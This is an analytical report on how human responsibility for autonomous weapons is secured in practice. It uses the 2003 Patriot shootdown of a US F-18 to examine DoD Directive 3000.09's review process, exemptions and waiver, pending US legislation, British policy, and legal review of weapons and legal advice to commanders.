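# Human responsibility for autonomous weapons in practice: authorization levels, operator training and rules of engagement

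## What it takes for a person to be responsible for a weapon's engagement

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had weapons of roughly this kind for decades, chiefly in air defence, where missiles and aircraft can arrive faster than a crew can deal with them one at a time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries have air defence systems, and catalogues automated or autonomous features in 28 such systems. Governments that field these weapons say that a human remains responsible for what the weapons hit. In practice, that responsibility depends on who approves the weapon, who may let it fire automatically, which rules and legal advice bind that person, and how the crew learns the job.

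In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18. Patriot is an air and missile defence system in which a radar finds objects, a computer classifies them and a crew oversees the launchers. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) uses a scheme from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, to divide a Patriot engagement into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A person can change the outcome at each step.

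Observing means working out what the object is and whose it is. The radar detects it, the computer assigns it a class, and the crew adds whatever it knows from outside, such as the presence of friendly aircraft. In this case, electromagnetic interference had produced a track (the computer's running record of a moving object) for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew then orients itself. It judges whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom force is allowed) make it a valid target. An incoming ballistic missile is among the easiest cases under those rules, so a crew that believed the classification had little reason to hesitate.

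The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but after an earlier friendly-fire shootdown the units kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look. Nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

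An operator can intervene even in the last step, act, by aborting a Patriot missile in flight, but nobody aborted this one. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

### Consent and objection

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until a human authorizes the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it. An operator who does nothing in automatic mode, because they are confused or looking at the wrong part of the screen, therefore in effect permits the engagement.

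Requiring the operator's consent before firing carries its own risk, because holding fire against a real missile may kill the people underneath it. Hawley, who argued for years against using automatic mode on aircraft, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too brief for a human to work through directly. Consent can also be empty if the operator approves whatever the computer recommends without checking it (automation bias). In automatic mode, the engagement goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so the operator has to notice an error, be sure enough of it to act, and act before impact at the latest.

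The F-18 engagement does not fit cleanly into either of the two. Standby made automatic mode work something like a consent arrangement, because nothing could launch until a person gave an order. But the person who gave the order did not realize that it served as consent.

The US military's categories, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, follow the same line. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Nearly everything else may be automatic, including finding, tracking and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in. A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft; "any tank of this model" is too broad. An *autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets by itself after activation. An *operator-supervised*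 autonomous weapon is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to more popular phrases. It describes the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for weapons that run with neither operator selection nor supervision. On these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in one mode and operator-supervised in the other.

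Other governments have not agreed on any of this, and even people in Washington use the terms inconsistently. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

One limit of the US categories is that they sort weapons by design. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its makers built in a way to intervene, whether or not a given crew could have used it in a given engagement. Hawley, after decades with Patriot, thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

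### What US policy asks for

The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The rule does not require a human to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that it requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of the weapon. A commander who switches on an air defence system for one night, over one base, against incoming rockets has exercised such judgment even if nobody looks at the individual rockets. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

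The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines weapons that need no further operator input after activation, and it sets out a procedure for approving them. Officials do not always describe the policy this way. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

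Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for carrying the elastic phrase over from the 2012 version of the directive without clarifying it. The wording may also change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. This puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the think tank CSIS.

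On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that makes its own attempt to spell out what human judgment involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." The phrase is odd because people exercise control or judgment, but they have, bear or accept responsibility, and these are not all the same thing.

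### Three senses of "responsible"

Someone can be responsible for an engagement by having a duty to see that it goes properly. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. They have this duty before anything has happened, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

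Someone or something can also be responsible by being the cause. The F-18 engagement had many causes: the interference, the false classification, the choice of automatic mode, the director's order and the missile's seeker. Most of these are not people. Being responsible can also mean having to explain afterwards what happened and take any blame or punishment due. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew much the same distinctions in the 1960s.

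Even without automation, the different senses of responsibility can apply to different people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He had the duty and accepted that he was answerable, but he contributed to the causing only by giving permission, while others supplied the mistaken reports and fired the shots.

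Official statements about autonomous weapons mostly concern duty and answerability. The defense official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is coherent as a rule about who must answer, and a military can make it true by issuing an order, but an order cannot make it fair to blame the person it names.

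### Four conditions for blaming someone fairly

Moral philosophers have long held that a person can be blamed for something only if they could have made things go differently and knew, or were in a position to know, what was going on. Present-day philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge condition. Aristotle gave a version of both in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he wrote that we excuse people for what they did under force or in ignorance of the circumstances.

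Control requires both *authority*, meaning that the decision was this person's to take, and *time and means to intervene*, meaning a working way to stop the weapon and enough time to use it. In a military organization, these often belong to different people. For example, a junior operator at the console may have no right to use the switch, and the general who does may be a hundred miles away.

*Knowledge* has several parts. Bode and Watts studied four air defence systems whose crews had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft, and they say an operator needs three things for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system makes its targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; an understanding of the situation outside; and the capacity to scrutinize the machine's output instead of over-trusting it. They add that the operator should be able to abort, which belongs under *means*.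 An operator may have one of these without the others. The tactical director in 2003 may have had a fair picture of the air situation as the screens showed it, and still either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would fire on their own once the launchers were ready.

The fourth condition, a *record*, allows others to find out whether the person was at fault, though it has no bearing on the fault itself. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it concluded that there had been enough evidence after launch to call off the engagement. Hawley thought that the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board had judged with hindsight. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the displays showed at each second and how the director had learned to interpret them. Without that information, people tend to be blamed for their rank or their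 proximity to the event.

Aristotle thought ignorance was not always an excuse, because we blame people for ignorance that is their own fault, as when they are drunk. In the F-18 case, this counts against the Army more than against the director. Hawley defends the crews on the grounds that they did what they had been trained to do, in a command climate that encouraged trust in the system. If that is right, the fault lies largely with those who set the training and the climate, and they had authority, knowledge and much more time. Hawley had warned in writing about automation in air defence in 1992.

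A harder dispute is over when a person must meet the conditions. On the US reading, a commander can meet them early, by understanding the weapon and choosing sensibly where and when to switch it on. Similarly, we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though the driver had no control at the moment of the crash. Bode and Watts think early judgment is not enough. They hold that control at the point of use is decisive, and that air defence operators have ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The early-judgment view seems sound to the extent that the commander could have foreseen the kind of error that occurred, and it gets weaker as the weapon runs longer, over a wider area, and among more things it might mistake for a target.

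### The instruments

Militaries try to secure these conditions through several practical measures. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that operators will have the means to intervene and the training to understand what they are supervising. Lawyers review the weapon and advise the commanders who use it, which provides knowledge of what the law permits. Rules of engagement establish authority by specifying who may order fire at what. Mode authority, the power to switch a system into automatic operation, is another form of authority, and whoever holds it also decides how much time everyone else will have to act. Training gives operators the knowledge they need, and certification is a formal finding that they have met the required standard. An abort control gives the operator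 the means to call off an attack after launch, if there is still time to use it.

None of these six exists mainly to produce a record, but Directive 3000.09 does call for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and for data collection after a weapon enters service. The Senate committee's draft would go further by requiring the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and to set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

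## Approval to develop and field an autonomous weapon

In the United States, most of the decision to acquire an autonomous weapon goes through the ordinary process for buying weapons, which includes budgeting, testing and legal review. For some autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense also requires a senior review under Directive 3000.09. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

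Three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, and any one of them can block it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, decide both times. The third official before development is the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, it is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees how the department buys and maintains its weapons.

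For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering the product. Smaller programmes reach the equivalent point after a preliminary design review. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come before this and need no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the military acquired it, so even a prototype needs senior approval before it is fielded.

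### What the officials check

Before development, the officials must verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the military expects to use the weapon. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The design and the concept for using it must together account for risks to non-targets. The design must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by enemy jamming or hacking. The officials also check for a realistic test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, a plan for following the department's AI principles.

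The directive's standard is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing, and it leaves the officials to judge what is acceptable.

Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need evidence that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training together allow appropriate human judgment. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. Operators and commanders must have and use training that explains what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. The officials also check that the lawyers have finished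 their review and that someone will monitor the weapon in service for changes in its surroundings, data or use that make failures more likely.

This list would have been useful before the F-18 shootdown. Officials reviewing Patriot against it in 2002 would have had to ask whether crews understood that a launcher brought to ready in automatic mode would fire by itself, and whether the display made that clear.

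An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also triggers the review, unless an exemption applies. The directive does not define "substantially". This hardly matters for a missile that gets one upgrade a decade, but when a drone's target-recognition software changes every few weeks, somebody in the programme has to keep deciding whether the drone needs to be reviewed again.

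### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks that come too fast, or in too great a number, for a crew to handle one by one). The targets must be materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
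3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels deployed on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

An exempt weapon does not need the senior officials' approval, but it still has to meet the directive's general requirements on testing, controls, training and human judgment, and it needs a legal review. The programme is also supposed to document why the weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

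The directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about whether each exemption applies and whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon. If any answer is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition process. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode that guards an air base against ballistic missiles selects and engages targets by itself, so it is not semi-autonomous. But it is exempt from senior approval because a crew supervises it and can stop an engagement, its targets are missiles, the attack is time-critical and people work at the base. Both the 2012 and the 2023 versions of the directive exempt the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The Phalanx gun, which fires automatically at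 missiles that get close to a ship, also meets the conditions, as does most automatic air defence now in service, because it exists to stop fast or massed attacks on bases and ships. Senior officials therefore do not have to approve the autonomy of the weapons with the longest record of automatic fire, including Patriot, which shot down the F-18.

Whether a Patriot battery is exempt is less clear when the target is an aircraft, because an aircraft is materiel but usually has a person in it, and the directive does not address this. The exemption also depends on how a commander uses the battery. The heads of the combatant commands, who run US operations in each region, must not use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval. The exemption would no longer apply if one of them sent the battery forward to ambush enemy aircraft in automatic mode, with no base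 or crewed platform to defend.

A munition that an operator fires at one particular tank is semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because the operator chose the tank. This is true even if the munition steers itself or locks on to the tank only after launch. If it locks on after launch, though, the exemption requires the crew to launch it so that the chosen tank is, as far as possible, the only thing in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

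If the operator sends the same munition to find any tank of a given model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a specific target group and the software selects which tank to hit. The munition is not defending a base, a ship or a drone, and its force is lethal, so every answer in the flow chart is no and the munition needs the senior review.

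The hardware may be identical in the two tank cases, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the weapon has no autonomous mode. If the makers build in a mode that searches for any tank of that model, the whole munition needs the review, even if crews only ever send it at single tanks. If the makers add that mode later in a software update, the update triggers the review. But the test is what the military intends, so a munition that could technically hunt for tanks seems to be exempt if the military means to use it only against chosen ones.

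The last case, an interceptor that defends an uncrewed vessel, is exempt from the review as long as an operator supervises it, the vessel is on operations and the targets are materiel. It would need the review if it fired at people or if its makers gave the operator no way to intervene. These terms are oddly looser than those for a weapon that defends a crewed ship, which is exempt only against time-critical or saturation attacks.

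This exemption was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in it "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending the drone. Kallenborn's example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it strays near an enemy tank formation, it can attack the tanks, which usually have crews inside, without senior approval for that use.

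The 2023 revision also extended the air defence exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places. Breaking Defense took this to mean that a weapon may fire even if the network has failed and no supervisor is on site. The text does not quite say this, because it describes the weapon as being away from the base, not from its operator. But a weapon counts as operator-supervised because of how its makers designed it, so losing the link during an attack would not obviously change its category.

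### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The request must come from the Vice Chairman or one of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require anyone to hold the review once the emergency is over.

The waiver covers only the senior review, so the general requirements for testing, human judgment and legal review still apply. In practice, though, the military has had little time to test a weapon it needs urgently.

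### What the public knows about the review

In 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or the department had waived it for any that did. Another possible explanation is that the relevant programmes may not have been far enough along. Even in 2023, the most advanced ones, such as the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experiments.

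By 2023 the Pentagon had become less forthcoming. On January 30 it briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, reported that when the groups asked about past use of the review, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. A spokesperson gave much the same answer that September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). That answer does not really explain the refusal, since the 2019 statement had given a number without naming any weapon. The change might mean a review had taken place by then, or only that the press office had become more careful.

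Congress has since demanded more for itself. The Congressional Research Service lists three requirements, each from a different annual defense act:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to explain it.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires a comprehensive report every year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
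- The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The annual reports go to the defense committees, and no public version seems to exist. Some legislators may know how many reviews and waivers there have been, but the public has only the 2019 statement. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. That winter the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let it use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. But the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

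### Whether the directive has changed

The January 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that a Pentagon AI memo from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order that month requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took it to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, but that would not in itself repeal them. In late March the Congressional Research Service still described the human-judgment requirement as current policy and gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The White House memorandum of June 5 also ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, which would have been strange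 if its central rule had already been removed.

The yearly reviews that follow the update are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). This requirement concerns authority and would not by itself give an operator more knowledge or time. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask what protections the new version would contain (Vincent, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that was buying autonomous systems in bulk, had anyone working specifically on civilian harm (Gallego, 2026).

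The 90-day period ended on September 3, and three months later the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. It may have finished one without publishing it, in which case it would have had to tell the defense committees.

The directive would cover considerably more systems if it treated some software as a weapon. The flow chart starts from a proposed weapon, which people usually picture as a missile or a drone. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones can itself select and engage targets, and should count as an autonomous weapon when it does so without an operator. At present, if such software recommends a target and a person approves it, the drone that flies to the target is semi-autonomous and exempt, even if the person approves forty recommendations an hour without checking any of them.

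### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy. A deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, and a future deputy secretary could weaken the policy by approving a new one. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would put the existing review process into law, so weakening that process would take another act of Congress.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that human operators be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in or terminate its actions. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it must give its controllers adequate monitoring data. These requirements are in addition to the target-selection records and incident repository described earlier.

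Most of this came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only categorical ban is on any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

NOTUS points out that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, and this seems right. The bill mostly describes equipment: a way to stop the weapon, a display and a log. The stop control helps the crew intervene, the log helps provide a record, and the display helps somewhat with the crew's knowledge. But no equipment list can ensure that the crew has time to use the stop control. The target-selection records may be the most valuable part, because arguments about mistaken engagements often depend on how the machine had classified the target and what the crew could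 see.

The draft's testing provisions would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense act on June 4, Roll Call reported in *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

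Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate defense funding bill, still cites the defense act by its Senate bill number. If the House and Senate do not agree on a text before the current Congress ends in early January, both versions lapse.

### A different ladder in Britain

Under Joint Service Publication 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, project teams assess the risks of an AI system and refer riskier projects to more senior people for approval. The policy's current standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

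The American rule sets a single threshold for sending a weapon to the three top officials. Under a risk-based rule like Britain's, an air defence system is not exempt just because it belongs to a certain category, since somebody still has to rate its risk. However, the rating starts with the project team, which wants its project to go ahead. The British policy also covers only AI, so it might not apply to an older air defence computer that classifies tracks by fixed rules, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomy of any kind.

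### Whether the review does anything

The argument for the review is that it can influence a programme even if it never takes place, because a manager who expects three senior officials to ask for demonstrated controls and training has a reason to fix them early or to leave out a doubtful autonomous mode. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department saw the original directive as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems, which is some evidence that it has deterred people.

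But this is evidence of confusion as much as of quality control. A manager who thinks the review is a disguised ban will drop good proposals along with bad ones, and Lawfare treats the effect as a drawback. Any deterrence that came from confusion should also have faded since 2023, when the department added the flow chart and a working group that tells programmes whether they need the review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was meant as a green light for commanders and project managers.

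Critics think the exemptions and the waiver mean that the review rarely applies. In 2023, Human Rights Watch objected that the revised directive kept the waiver. No weapon had needed the review by 2019, which is consistent with the critics' view but equally consistent with the deterrence view, because the count would also be zero if the review had deterred every weak proposal. The written justifications for each exemption and any waivers could settle the matter, but the public has seen neither.

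The argument that the exemptions cover familiar weapons and save senior officials' attention for new ones is fairly convincing for a munition that an operator sends at a single tank, but much less so for air defence. An automatic air defence system qualifies for exemption partly because it is operator-supervised, which depends only on its design. Before fielding, the senior officials would check, among other things, whether a real crew can step in, given its actual training and displays, so the exemption assumes something that the review is meant to establish. The service that fields the weapon still has to check this, but it is also the service that asked for the weapon.

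Pentagon officials are under pressure to move quickly in late 2026. A November 5 memo from Hegseth instructs them to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they defend bases or only jam drones.

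The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planning memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Directive 3000.09 requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit their weapons for review. The updated directive will have to specify whether the new command has the same duty.

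## Legal review of weapons and legal advice to commanders

Before a military service acquires a weapon, its lawyers review whether troops could use it lawfully in the setting it is meant for. Once the weapon is in service, they advise commanders on particular operations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers both duties. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to help commanders apply the Conventions and the Protocol.

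The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so neither article binds it by treaty. It does much the same as a matter of policy, and has reviewed weapons under such a policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons to follow two broader directives, 5000.01 on buying weapons and 2311.01 on the Pentagon's law of war programme.

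### Reviewing the weapon

A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for a weapon that selects its own targets, the answer depends on how reliably the software can tell targets from everything else in particular surroundings, so the reviewer needs test results. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. For example, an automatic gun that is lawful on a warship in the open sea may be unlawful to leave running beside an airport.

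The Department of Defense (2017) told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that it had no single procedure for legal reviews of weapons. Army and Navy regulations assigned the reviews to each service's Judge Advocate General, its top uniformed lawyer. The Air Force's Judge Advocate General could delegate them to a directorate for operations and international law. These lawyers support the acquisition process but do not run it.

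US policy is narrower than Article 36 in one respect. In 2017 the Pentagon did not specifically require reviews of new *methods* of warfare, though a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often consider any new method suggested for its use. This matters for air defence, where the only new thing may be a decision to leave decades-old hardware in automatic mode over a busy area.

### Advice before there is a target

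The 2006 version of Directive 2311.01, which the Pentagon quoted in its 2017 answers, called for qualified legal advisers at all levels of command. It also required the heads of the combatant commands to have lawyers review all plans and rules of engagement. A revised directive replaced the 2006 version in July 2020.

The advice mostly concerns three rules. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military. These rules also apply to defensive fire, because the Protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

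In a planned air strike, a lawyer can review the target beforehand and answer questions during the operation. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Philip Breedlove, a retired general who was NATO's top commander in Europe, described a commander turning to the lawyer in the middle of a combat operation. A commander cannot do this when a battery fires seconds after its radar detects something. Useful advice has to come before the commander switches on automatic mode, and it has to cover the settings: what class of target the battery may engage, over what area, for how long, and under what conditions the crew will switch it off.

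When a weapon selects its own targets, the commander is judging a rule for firing at whatever meets certain criteria. The commander assesses distinction by examining those criteria and how often they pick out the wrong thing, and proportionality by considering the range of engagements the rule could produce, including where the wreckage would fall. The duty to call off a bad attack remains, but it has little practical effect unless somebody is watching and can stop the missile.

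Legal advice at this stage can add to a commander's knowledge and make a later excuse of ignorance harder to accept, but the commander must still answer for the unit's actions, whatever the lawyer said. Baker and colleagues, who include two former senior military lawyers from the Army and one from the Navy, quote the usual formula that "JAGs advise; commanders decide" (a JAG is a military lawyer, from "judge advocate general").

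### A battery beside a civil air corridor

Suppose a battery protects an air base from missiles, airliners use a corridor twenty kilometres away, and the commander wants to switch the battery to automatic mode tonight. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a checklist for this situation, but the legal rules and the F-18 shootdown suggest questions an adviser should ask.

The adviser should first ask whether the battery needs automatic mode. If the expected threat is slow drones that take several minutes to arrive, the crew may have time to authorize each shot, and the duty to take feasible precautions is then a reason to use semi-automatic mode. If the threat is ballistic missiles, the crew probably will not have time to do so.

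The adviser should next ask whether the battery will fire automatically only at ballistic missiles or also at aircraft. The adviser also needs to know what speed, height and flight path make the computer classify a track as hostile, and whether an airliner that has left the corridor or lost its transponder (the radio that identifies it) could match those criteria. Restricting the battery to ballistic missiles greatly reduces the risk to aircraft, but the battery that shot down the F-18 was engaging a missile that did not exist. The adviser should therefore ask what the interceptor does if it finds nothing where the computer predicted a missile. If its seeker will lock on to the nearest aircraft, airliners in the corridor are at risk even if none of them meets the criteria.

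The legal adviser should ask whether the crew can block automatic fire into the sector that contains the civil air corridor, whether an interceptor aimed elsewhere would have to cross the corridor, and whether the crew has live civil flight data or only the previous night's schedule. Closing or moving the corridor for a few hours may be the most effective precaution. The battery commander usually cannot order this, so the adviser should also ask who can and whether anyone has called them.

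The duration of a permission matters because a small nightly risk accumulates. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 airliners an hour pass for ten hours a night, and each has a one in 10,000 chance that the battery will mistake it for a target and fire before the crew can intervene. The chance of at least one mistaken engagement is about 4% on one night and about 70% over thirty nights. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. Interference can corrupt a radar picture for hours, so an average error rate may be a poor guide to a particular night. Still, a commander who accepts the risk for one night has not accepted it for a month, so the permission should lapse unless somebody renews it.

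The conditions for switching off should be specific enough for a tired crew to apply. They might include losing the flight data, losing contact with headquarters, a track that no other sensor can confirm, or a wave of diverted airliners. The adviser should also ask what the crew's orders do in each mode. In 2003 an order to bring launchers to ready had the effect of an order to fire. A lawyer might have exposed the problem by asking someone to walk through that sequence aloud.

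Finally, the adviser should write down the settings, the reasons and the time. Without that record, an investigator can judge what the crew did at the console but not whether the commander put them in a reasonable position.

A lawyer cannot answer most of these questions alone, because engineers know the error rates, air traffic controllers know the traffic, and the crew knows what the display looks like during a night shift. The adviser's job is to insist on answers before the switch and to tell the commander when nobody has them.

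### When the original review goes out of date

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military intends to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A software update can therefore trigger a review, although the directive does not specify how large a modification has to be. After an update, testers must identify any new operating state it has created, which a legal reviewer could then examine.

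The directive has a bigger gap when a weapon is moved to new surroundings. It calls for monitoring to detect changes in the operating environment, but the response it lists is more testing. A new senior review would include another legal review, but most automatic air defence systems are exempt from senior review. If a service moves an unmodified air defence battery from a desert to the edge of an international airport, the directive does not clearly require another legal review. Commanders must still use the battery in a way consistent with its design and testing, so the local legal adviser may be the only lawyer in a position to notice that it was never tested in such surroundings.

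Machine learning makes legal reviews harder to time. Wood and Hamilton point out that deployed models benefit from retraining on fresh data from the theatre, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the training data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A review that starts only when the product is ready will lag behind development, and any defect it finds means redoing all the work that depends on the defective part.

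Wood and Hamilton propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that systems are reviewed while they are being developed. Firms would decide when to consult the advisers, who would not add a new layer of oversight. Wood and Hamilton prefer this to cutting rules, because some rules exist as a result of past accidents. They concede that no bureaucratic reform removes the difficulty of testing these systems quickly.

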